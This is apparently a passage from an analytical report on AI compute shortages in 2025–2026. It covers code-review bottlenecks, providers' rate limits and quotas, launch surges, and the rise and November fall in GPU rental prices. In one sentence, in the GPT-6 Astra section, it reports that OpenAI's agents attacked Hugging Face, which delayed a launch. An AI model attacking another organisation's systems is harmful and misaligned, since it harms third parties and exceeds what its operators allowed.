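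Epoch AI derived the developers' demand of 4 billion from requests with 25,000 tokens of input. At that length the ceiling is 6 billion, so it would cover the demand. The ceiling of 500 million, an eighth of the demand, is for 128,000-token requests, so comparing it with the 4 billion mixes request lengths.

With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the same budgets would buy less output. Meta's total would come to about 180,000 output tokens per employee per day, and 14 million developers using that much would need about 30 million tokens per second, well within the ceiling. A $300 allowance spent on Kimi K2.6 would buy about 6.7 million output tokens a day, if the price per input token stays the same. At that rate, the developers would need about 1.1 billion tokens per second, roughly twice the ceiling.

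Even this may overstate the shortage. Epoch AI assumes input is reused when it calculates what $300 buys, but not when it calculates the ceiling on supply. Full reuse would raise that ceiling to perhaps 1.8 billion tokens per second. Developers would then strain the supply only if nearly all of them spent as much as Apple's best-funded engineers.

Potential demand and computing capacity have both grown since Epoch AI compared them. In a 2026 survey, more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily, which raises their potential demand by about half. Capacity for agents' workloads grew by much more over roughly the same period.

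Developers are also a small part of the potential demand. The number of individual Codex users who aren't developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, from a base that OpenAI does not give. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, published in August 2026, one in five US workers said AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. If a billion knowledge workers each used AI as much as the average Meta employee, they would need almost 12 billion output tokens per second, about twice the ceiling for requests of 25,000 tokens.

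Human pace and computing capacity limit different kinds of use. Reading speed limits how many tokens a person can use if they read every answer, and even a billion such people leave most of the chips free unless they want long inputs, heavy reasoning or video. When people run agents without reading each step, the number they start depends instead on what they can pay and how many chips are available.

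### Review

People may still want to check an agent's work before they use it. In software, they usually do this through pull requests, in which a developer proposes a change to a program's code and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so neither tokens nor money held its developers back.

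By April 2026 the number of pull requests per active developer had doubled. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. At first this caused delays. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before volume surged, and at least 114 hours at the peak. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to completion, even when compared with changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

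The company then got around the bottleneck by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically. The remaining human review never quite regained its earlier speed. In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment still took at least 73 hours.

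The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure can miss defects that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and developers chose for themselves when to adopt it. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, not 2.

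Human review did less to limit token use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request grew about twelvefold. Dollars are an imperfect measure of tokens, and the code changes also became larger, but an agent can clearly use far more computing without producing proportionally more finished work. A company's demand for computing may therefore keep growing even when it is short of reviewers.

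Studies of public code give more mixed evidence on how tight the bottleneck is. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents studied merged faster on average than those from people, possibly because they were narrower in scope. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that agents' work merged faster in every month it covers and was reviewed less than people's, although review has become more common over time. Projects that merge changes without review seem to decide based on risk, skipping review more often when an agent has written tests than when it has fixed a bug.

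A project that skips review will also merge quickly, so faster merging doesn't show that reviewers have time to spare. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five coding agents, finds that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot already take several human reviews each. It concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck, although agents' changes in popular projects showed signs of security problems no more often than people's did.

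Some companies have removed the human limit. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes "factories" at OpenAI and StrongDM, a software company, where agents develop programs with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code. How long review limits agents therefore depends partly on how much risk a company will accept. A bank or a hospital has more reason to keep human review than a company testing a prototype.

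Academic publishing faces the same pressure. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible scientific papers in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI systems eventually to write and review the papers. The software company had already moved most of its review to AI. Replacing human reviewers lets agents finish more work, but it also increases the computing needed for each piece of work, because automated reviews use tokens too.

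## How a provider rations when demand exceeds capacity

When demand exceeds what a provider's chips can serve, customers get slower answers, error messages or new restrictions, depending on how the provider responds.

### What happens as load rises

Speed per user falls first. On the idealised GB200 rack described earlier, it more than halves as the number of users rises from 870 to 2,000. Once speed reaches the lowest level the provider is willing to offer, or the rack runs out of memory for KV caches, further requests wait in a queue.

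Because requests arrive irregularly, queues form even before the chips are fully busy. In the simplest model from queueing theory, a machine handles one request at a time, and both arrivals and processing times are random. The average time from sending a request to receiving the whole answer is then

T = S ÷ (1 − ρ)

where S is the average processing time and ρ is the average load as a share of capacity. If processing takes 2 seconds, a user waits 4 seconds in total at 50% load, 20 seconds at 90% and 200 seconds at 99%. A rack that serves hundreds of users at once absorbs random arrivals better, so its delays stay short until it is closer to full, but then they rise steeply too.

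A queue keeps growing for as long as requests arrive faster than the provider can answer them. If a service can answer 100 requests per second and 110 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every second. After ten minutes, 6,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes a minute to reach the front. Some users give up and try again, and the chips may process both the abandoned request and its replacement, so useful output can fall when demand is highest. A provider that refuses some requests immediately may therefore answer more people than one that accepts them all.

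### Capacity for the busiest hours

Suppose demand is 200 units for eight hours of the day and 50 for the other sixteen, an average of 100. A provider that wants to serve everyone on time needs enough chips for 200 units, so half of its capacity is idle on average unless it uses the off-peak hours for training or work that can wait.

A product launch causes a less predictable peak. A company that bought enough chips for its most popular launch ever would have little use for many of them a month later, unless ordinary demand had caught up. Owning fewer chips and rationing for a while therefore makes commercial sense.

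### The tools

The most direct tool is a limit on requests or tokens per minute. One way to enforce it is a rule that engineers call a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits, but a provider can let each permit stand for one token of text. Suppose a customer's bucket holds at most 60,000 permits and refills at 1,000 per second. A coding agent whose requests use 25,000 tokens each can send two at once, which leaves 10,000 permits. It then has to wait 15 seconds before it can send the third, and after that it can send one every 25 seconds. In any period of t seconds, the customer can use at most

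60,000 + 1,000 × t

tokens. This allows short bursts but holds long-run use to 60,000 tokens a minute.

A provider that limits each customer's rate of use still has to guess how many customers will be active at once. If 100,000 customers may each use 1,000 tokens per second, their allowances add up to 100 million tokens per second. A provider that expects a tenth of that demand needs enough chips for 10 million tokens per second. If half the customers use their full allowance at once, the service is overloaded even though nobody has exceeded a limit.

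Daily and weekly quotas limit how much a person can use over a longer period. In November 2026, some free users of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported reaching a daily limit after less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for a week. Limiting length can save a lot of chip time because each answer takes much more computation when the context is long.

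Providers can also serve paying customers first, which makes the free service very sensitive to paid demand. For example, if a company has 100 units of capacity and subscribers want 80, only 20 are left for free users. If free users want 60, they get a third of what they want. If paid demand then grows by a quarter, to 100 units, free users get nothing.

A company can keep new demand away by delaying a launch or closing sign-ups. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions in July 2026, days after it released Kimi K3, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

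Other measures reduce the computing each request takes. Many models have an effort setting that determines how much hidden reasoning they do, and a provider can lower the default. Rate limits and unexpectedly high quota use spoiled Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company then adjusted the system in October 2026 to write shorter output and hand fewer parts of a task to additional agents, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*. It also gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly quota.

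A provider can switch users to a smaller, weaker model instead of refusing them. The Decoder (2025) reported that after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI planned to move users who reached their message cap to "mini" versions until the cap reset.

Off-peak discounts move demand to quieter hours. In the example with 200 units by day and 50 by night, if a discount led customers to move a quarter of the daytime work to the night, the peak would fall to 150 and the night-time load would rise to 75. The provider could then do the same work with a quarter fewer chips. Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to count peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' allowances works the same way, but with a penalty instead of a discount.

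Under metered pricing, customers pay for what they use, so they have a reason to skip work that isn't worth its cost. A flat fee gives them no such reason until they hit a limit. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the use of outside agent tools on its paid plans to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) suggests that flat-rate subscriptions may not survive the spread of agents.

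### The image surge of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator in ChatGPT based on its GPT-4o model. It had planned to open the tool to subscribers first and to free users later that day, but subscribers used it so heavily that the company postponed the free rollout. In *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*, Orosz (2025) interviewed two of OpenAI's engineering leaders, who had expected growth similar to that after the company's previous image tool, in October 2023. Instead, people began turning their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and the results spread across social media.

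On 27 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "our GPUs are melting". He announced temporary rate limits while the company made its image-generation tool more efficient, and said free users would soon get three images a day. Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that Altman didn't say what the other limits were. OpenAI began a gradual rollout to free users the same day, and use rose sharply again, above all in India.

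Demand peaked again on Monday, 31 March. Altman wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in the last hour, which had taken five days when the service launched, according to TechSpot. eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues* (2025) also quotes his warning that new releases would be late, things would break and the service would sometimes be slow. On Tuesday he announced that all free users now had the image generator, NE Herald reported.

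Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that over 130 million users generated more than 700 million images in the first week, in a post quoted by Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. Orosz gives the same number of images but a figure of 100 million users, which counts only new sign-ups rather than everyone who used the tool.

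By Lightcap's numbers, the average user made five or six images in the week, less than one a day. The overload came mainly from the number of users rather than heavy use by each. A limit of three images a day would have allowed those 130 million people to make 2.7 billion in a week, almost four times as many as they did.

The tool's design made the peak harder to handle. Once an image had started, it occupied chips and memory until it finished, and the system couldn't pause it or restart it later. Over a few days and nights, the engineers built a second version that could put requests aside. When load was too high, free users' requests waited in a queue, and the system produced their images once it had computing capacity to spare. The engineers' general rule is to let the service slow down before they turn people away.

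Besides a shortage of chips, the provider had bottlenecks that more GPUs would not have fixed. The systems that stored the images reached their limits, the databases were overloaded, and the sign-up system nearly failed.

OpenAI also took computing capacity from research. Altman said so in May 2025, according to Okemwa's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, later called the decision "sacrificing the future for the present" in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

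Orosz writes that OpenAI returned to its normal rate limits shortly after the peak. He gives no date, but his article appeared on 13 May, so the emergency limits lasted less than seven weeks.

### Who came first after GPT-5

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 put a different part of OpenAI's business under strain. Traffic through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models, doubled within 48 hours until computing capacity held it back, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). On 12 August, The Stack reported the order in which Altman said OpenAI would allocate its computing:

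1. Existing ChatGPT subscribers would get more total use than before GPT-5.
2. API customers would get the capacity that OpenAI had already allocated or promised to them.
3. The free version of ChatGPT would get better.
4. New API demand would come last.

OpenAI put free users ahead of companies that wanted to start paying for the API or buy more than it had promised them, so payment alone didn't determine priority. Subscribers faced no cut, so the shortage fell largely on business that OpenAI had not yet taken on.

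Altman estimated that the API had room to grow by about 30%. If traffic had kept doubling every 48 hours, it would have filled that room in about 18 hours, though launch surges don't continue at that pace for long. He expected OpenAI's computing capacity to double over the following five months, so new hardware would take months to bring relief, while engineers had rewritten the image generator in a few days.

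### Weekly limits on Claude Code

On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, to start on 28 August alongside the existing limits that reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. In its email to customers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic said that Claude Code had grown very quickly, that some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, and that others were running the agent around the clock, which affected capacity for everyone.

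In public posts quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic put more weight on cost. It said one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", presumably in dollars at its list prices, which would be around a hundred times the monthly fee or more.

A five-hour limit does little to stop this kind of use. A week contains 33 full five-hour periods. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, might use ten of them, while an agent that runs day and night can use all 33. A weekly limit caps the total, but it is a crude way to relieve the busiest hours because an hour of use at night counts as much as an hour at the peak. It is better suited to limiting the cost of each subscriber, although it also frees computing capacity whenever heavy users reach the limit before the week ends.

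Anthropic also introduced the limits as a change to its subscription plans, while Altman had described the image limits as temporary.

### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn of 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and a week later stopped selling its $200 subscription to new customers. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs its core products, wrote that these subscriptions "put the most strain on our systems" and that OpenAI wanted to take the smallest step that would keep access broad. He also admitted that the company had underestimated Astra's impact, according to Punto Informatico's *Tutti voglio Astra, OpenAI ferma l'abbonamento da 200 dollari*, which quotes the post. OpenAI had expanded its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

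OpenAI paused sales of its $200 plan to new customers only. Existing customers could keep and renew it, and the company still sold a $100 plan, its cheaper subscriptions and the API, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI stoppar nya Pro-kunder efter GPT-6-rusningen*. OpenAI gave no date for reopening sales. The $200 plan allows 20 times as much use as the basic Plus subscription. If Plus costs $20, customers on the $200 plan pay half as much for each unit of their allowance. OpenAI had therefore stopped offering new customers one of its cheapest ways to buy a lot of computing, which made sense both as a response to a shortage and as a way to protect its margins.

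Astra's launch had also been several weeks late, but the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* attributes that delay to security work after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

In November, ChatGPT subscribers began reaching their limits up to 40% faster, so an allowance that used to last seven days could run out in five. This time OpenAI said it was correcting a billing mistake from the launch of GPT-6.2 (Barlow, 2026, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*). For subscribers, the effect was much the same as if a shortage had caused the limit.

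### Telling a shortage from a pricing decision

The most useful evidence of a shortage is whether customers can buy more at a higher price. If a subscriber who reaches a limit can immediately continue at metered rates, the provider has computing available and the limit mainly controls what the flat fee covers, although a high metered price can still hide a shortage. If the provider also turns away new customers at metered rates, it is probably short of chips. OpenAI's August 2025 order of priority implied that the company might do this.

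Timing also helps show why a limit exists. A limit that tightens in the afternoon and relaxes at night suggests a lack of peak capacity, especially if answers also become slower and errors more common. A limit that stays the same at all hours is more likely to reflect cost. Another clue is whether the limit goes away when new chips arrive or when the company changes its plans.

By these tests, the image surge caused a real shortage, though not only of chips. The weekly Claude limits look more like a decision about cost that also eased the strain on capacity somewhat, and the pause in $200 subscriptions falls between the two. DeepSeek's limits are harder to judge because the company has not explained its policy. Its free users received messages about busy servers, and some suspect that it is preparing to charge for the service. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to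 choose between training, paid API customers and free chat.

None of these limits capped AI use as a whole. People made 700 million images in a week while OpenAI was rationing image generation. When Anthropic put outside agent tools behind a separate credit in May 2026, OpenAI tried to win over heavy users unhappy with the change. But a customer who leaves one provider needs another with spare capacity, which is harder to find when many are short at once. CNA reports that Chinese AI companies generally lack computing capacity because of American export controls on chips. Moonshot's apology and DeepSeek's new quotas came only three weeks apart.

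## The shortage of 2026 and the fall in chip rents that November

A provider that runs short of chips can rent more as long as other companies have some to spare. When the whole market is short, companies compete for the same chips and bid up rents. Rents are therefore better evidence of whether capacity held back AI use as a whole than any one provider's limits are. Two of Nvidia's main chips cost more than twice as much to rent in October 2026 as in January. Some rents fell sharply in November.

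### The spring shortage

Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, a pace of about sevenfold a year, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, Hindustan Times' reprint of an April Wall Street Journal article. If the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, it rose by only about 75% over the same months.

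Anthropic had more trouble keeping up with demand as its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. The Claude API was down for about 23 hours in the 90 days to 8 April, an uptime of 98.95%. Software companies usually promise 99.99%, which would have allowed 13 minutes of downtime. Not every outage comes from a lack of chips, but the peak-hour limits Anthropic had in late March, which applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, also point to a shortage.

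Some customers found capacity elsewhere. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model for his company's agent tool but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages. But OpenAI was also short of chips. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute computing capacity and that the company was giving up projects for lack of it. One of them was Sora, its video app, which OpenAI closed partly to free chips for coding and business products.

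Like Anthropic, other companies limited the use of their coding tools or changed how they charged for it. In early April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), OpenAI moved business customers of Codex from a price per message to a price per token. It also added a $100 subscription for long coding sessions and changed the cheaper Plus plan to favour short sessions spread over the week. On 10 April GitHub put new limits on Copilot, citing rapid growth and many simultaneous users. Anyone who reached a limit had to wait or switch to another model. Windsurf had introduced daily and weekly quotas in March.

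All these products rely on agents or video. Nothing similar happened in the spring to Google's search summaries, which reach far more people but use little computing per request.

### Growth in use against growth in capacity

Epoch AI bases its figure of tenfold yearly growth in demand on two counts of tokens processed, Google's own and Exponential View's for all providers. Capacity grows only 3.4-fold a year. If demand stands at D tokens per second and capacity at S, they meet after t years, when D × 10ᵗ = S × 3.4ᵗ. Solving for t gives

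t = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

The second logarithm is about 1.08. If demand is a quarter of capacity, the first logarithm is 1.39 and demand reaches capacity in about 1.3 years. If demand is a tenth of capacity, the first logarithm is 2.30 and demand reaches capacity in about 2.1 years.

The date when demand reaches capacity depends more on the growth rates than on the estimate of today's demand. Halving that estimate delays the date by only about eight months. If demand grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the wait would rise from 1.3 years to 3.6, or from 2.1 years to 6.

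Epoch AI's capacity estimate is for the end of 2025. Counting from then, even the shorter time ends in spring 2027, a year after the shortage. But the calculation assumes that every chip serves users and that demand is the same at all hours. If demand averages a quarter of total capacity and doubles at the busiest hour, and half the chips are used for research and training, the chips that serve users are already fully used at that hour at the end of 2025.

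The tenfold growth rate is also a weak measure of demand because it is based only on tokens that providers processed. It leaves out requests that providers refuse and requests that customers never send because of the price. If chips can produce only 100 tokens, the count is 100 whether people want 100 or 300. Once capacity is the limit, measured use can grow only as fast as capacity, however fast demand grows.

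Tokens processed also can't outgrow capacity for long. If they grew tenfold in a year while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the remaining factor of about three in other ways. They may have filled idle chips, moved chips from research to users, improved their software or served more requests with small models. Part of the growth may also be repeated input, which takes little computing. So tenfold growth up to the spring of 2026 is evidence that the market still had slack of some kind, but it doesn't show how much remained. Prices are more useful for estimating that.

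### Chip rents from February to October

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, either on demand or under contracts that last from a month to several years. Most large deals are private, and published prices differ with the length of the contract, the size of the cluster and the seller. S&P Global Energy says it began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips at the end of 2026 because prices are so hard to compare. Price changes over time within one index are more reliable than price differences between two indexes.

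The H100 has the longest price record. Its monthly prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* mostly fell until late 2025, as one would expect of an ageing chip. Then contract rents rose. The middle half of quotes ranged from $1.50 to $2.05 an hour in January 2026 and from $2.10 to $2.70 in April, an increase of about a third. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand rental as "Sold Out" from February to April, with no price.

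Its composite index for the same chip fell only from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March. The index gives the most weight to hyperscalers, whose prices may change slowly, and a listed price means little when no chips are available at that price. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find chips, and in *The Great GPU Shortage* it compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

Rents for newer chips rose faster. The most often quoted index comes from Ornn, a New York company that collects rental prices. Its figures for the B200, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, appear in the Wall Street Journal's article, on the investor Tunguz's blog and in the German report *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026).

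| Date in 2026 | Rent per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-February | $2.75 | Hindustan Times |
| Early March | $2.31 | Tunguz |
| About 10 April | $4.08 | Hindustan Times |
| Late April | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| 30 May | $6.11 | *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* |
| 21 June | $4.22 | *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* |

(The Journal mentions only a Blackwell chip, but the figures fit the B200.) The often-quoted rise of 48% in two months therefore leaves out a dip in between, and rents rose 2.6-fold from early March to the end of May. Chip factories and data centres can't expand supply within three months, so nearly all of the effect of higher demand is on the price. Tunguz points out that the jumps coincided with releases of new models, which may have drawn in users. But companies release models so often that almost any jump would closely follow a release.

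In April buyers also expected the shortage to last. Long contracts are usually cheaper per hour because the chips' owner gets a guaranteed customer, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later. CoreWeave, a large cloud company specialising in AI, had raised its prices by more than 20% and was asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

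Rents fell 31% in June, partly because customers had reached their budget limits. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April, after about 5,000 engineers took up Claude Code, and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Rents recovered to new summer highs in late July. They fell again, by 13%, between 20 July and 17 August, according to Dune, a data platform that uses Ornn's B200 index.

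By October, chip rents were far above their January levels. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The figures come from Ornn by way of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies. The rise in rents for old chips is especially strong evidence of a shortage, because customers who only wanted the newest hardware would have stopped renting old chips and those rents would have fallen.

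Sellers described the same shortage. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX, which rents out AI chips as well as launching rockets, could have rented out its computing "several times over", according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Nebius, another cloud company, had just seen prices rise in an auction of computing capacity and expected to sell all its 2027 capacity, as 고 reported in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Both companies profit when customers fear a shortage, but Musk also said that SpaceX had looked for outside capacity to run its own models, from H100s to Google's and Amazon's chips, and had found none.

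### The fall in November

A few weeks later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for others told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40% in recent weeks. Eugene Cheah, who heads the AI company Featherless AI, gave a smaller figure. He said he had just rented B200s and B300s (a newer Blackwell chip) for three to five years at up to 20% below October's average.

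On-demand rents fell less. Ornn's index for the B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. If the index was at its October level before the drop, renting a B200 still cost about twice as much afterward as in January.

The on-demand rate, which buyers pay for immediate use, reflects how scarce chips are now, while a three-year rent depends mostly on how scarce people expect them to be later. In April buyers had paid extra for future capacity. In November future capacity lost the most value, so expectations of a long shortage weakened more than the shortage itself.

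The largest known price cut came from SpaceX. On 25 November SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had lowered its asking price for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a cut of 20–35%. Musk confirmed the cut but said that rents for large training clusters were still rising, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The analyst firm New Street Research thinks SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Even $10 is well above most other published rents for the same chips, so SpaceX could have made this cut without any change in the rest of the market.

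SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic might not renew its contract with SpaceX for about 50,000 H200s. This does not show that Anthropic has chips to spare, because the contract runs until mid-2027 and neither company has confirmed the plan. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the cluster is about 50,000 H100e, less than half a percent of what was running worldwide at the end of 2025. At the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking, the H200s would bring in about $180 million a month. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total payments to SpaceX were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably stay a customer and that it wanted another 10 gigawatts of computing.

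There is more direct evidence that companies had rented too much. Brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*) that AI startups had overcommitted and were quietly looking for others to take over their servers. At an event where companies traded chip contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers. Such an event attracts people with contracts to get rid of, and without figures from earlier in the year, we can't tell whether the ratio had changed. But if the shortage had been as complete as Musk described in October, there would have been hardly any sellers.

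The fall in rents had several causes. On 16 November the US government announced restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Owners who had bought chips for Chinese customers began offering them to American ones. The hourly rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 about three and a half weeks later, according to Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks the market, cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A year earlier it had been $4.55. Liquid Compute's chief executive said the price had begun to fall during October, so the new rule can't explain all of the decline.

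Borrowing had also become more expensive, and delays in building data centres reduced the demand for new chips. Because of those delays, there can be unsold servers and a shortage of working ones at the same time. A server without a building or a power connection is surplus to the company that ordered it, which may sell it cheaply, but it adds nothing to the number of tokens the world can produce.

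Anthropic postponed training its next models until January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The delay may have freed chips for other work, though none of the reports on rents mentions it as a cause of the fall.

Prices partly recovered within days. SemiAnalysis saw a small rebound. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B200 rent of $9.52 on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week, and a B300 rent of $10.85, down 5.7%. It doesn't name its index, and its B300 figure is about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's from a few days earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still considers the world severely short of computing infrastructure. He may be right about the next few years, but OpenAI also needs investors to believe in the shortage.

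### Cheaper tokens from dearer chips

Chips became more expensive to rent while the tokens they produce became cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Higher output per chip explains part of the contradiction. If a chip's rent doubles from $3 to $6 an hour but better software or a smaller model lets it produce five times as many tokens, each token costs 60% less to make. AI companies may also be selling below cost to win customers. Low prices would then encourage people to use more than the chips can provide, and companies would have to limit use with quotas. OpenAI's September pause in sales of its $200 subscription fits this explanation.

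The result is mixed for Epoch AI's May forecast that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from the largest models. The average price of tokens can fall even as that happens, because customers switch to cheaper models. But a price war between the two companies best known for large models does not fit the forecast.

### Which uses give way

Epoch AI expects a shortage to divide users by what they can pay. Someone who reads AI answers for half an hour a day uses about 300,000 output tokens a month. Not counting input, these would cost $9 at GPT-5.5's price of around $30 per million tokens and $1.20 at Kimi K2.6's price. If GPT-5.5 became three times as expensive, most people who want a recipe or help with a letter would use the cheaper model. An engineer whose agent saves several hours of paid work a day could afford to stay with GPT-5.5.

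Everyday users lose access to the best current model, but their answers don't have to get worse, because small models improve quickly. Epoch AI expects small models in the near future to match today's best.

Sora was the first large product to be dropped in 2026, which fits Epoch AI's account, since video takes a lot of computing and viewers pay little for it. Paying agent users have been less secure than that account implies. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are also slowing their spending most, because a fairly cheap model can do much of the work. Uber limited its engineers' use of AI even though they were the kind of customers who should outbid everyone else.

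Small companies had the same problem and less money to deal with it. Customers renewing one-year H100 contracts with the Indian cloud company Neysa faced price increases of 50 to 70%, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. Scogo, an Indian startup, runs agents that monitor customers' computer systems day and night. Its monthly cloud bill had risen tenfold since September 2025, and it had set its prices without accounting for the cost of the agents' computing. Some startups moved from the leading companies' models to open-weight ones.

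A shortage therefore favours work that earns a lot for the computing it takes, whether that work is done by agents or in chat. It favours a lawyer's short question over an agent that runs all night on a task of little value.

### When capacity was the limit, and for whom

Computing capacity most clearly limited AI use from February to April 2026, both for anyone who wanted chips at short notice and for heavy users of coding agents during American working hours. On-demand H100s had sold out, so for a while buyers couldn't get one even by offering more money. From May to October companies could probably get chips if they paid enough, although Musk's account suggests that large amounts were still hard to find. In June the rent was high enough to drive some buyers away.

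A rented chip counts as taken even if it sits idle, and the subletting in November suggests that some companies had reserved more than they used. AI companies also used most of their computing for purposes other than serving paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság. The rest paid for training, research and free users, among other things. If chips were divided in about the same proportions as spending, and if the other chips were suitable, moving a quarter of the remaining 73% to paid use would have raised capacity for paying customers by about two thirds. Anthropic could have raised the limit that Claude subscribers reached in March by using less computing to develop its next model.

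Global AI use also kept growing through the shortage, and Phillips describes it as surging even in November. Limited capacity at most slowed that growth, and it is impossible to say by how much without knowing how many requests the shortage kept people from sending.

By late November the limit had eased for American companies that wanted a small cluster or a long contract, but it had probably tightened for Chinese developers. Some of the chips that Asian data centres were offering in the United States had been meant for those developers, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* warns that they may have less computing power and take longer to develop their models. Moving a chip from one customer to another doesn't change the world's capacity, so rents can fall in one country while the shortage worsens in another.

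## How fast the stock of AI chips is growing

The world's computing capacity rises when new AI chips start running. Most public figures for the number of chips come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The top of its 90% interval for one type of chip or one quarter is usually about twice the bottom, so small differences between its figures mean little.

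### Chips sold and chips running

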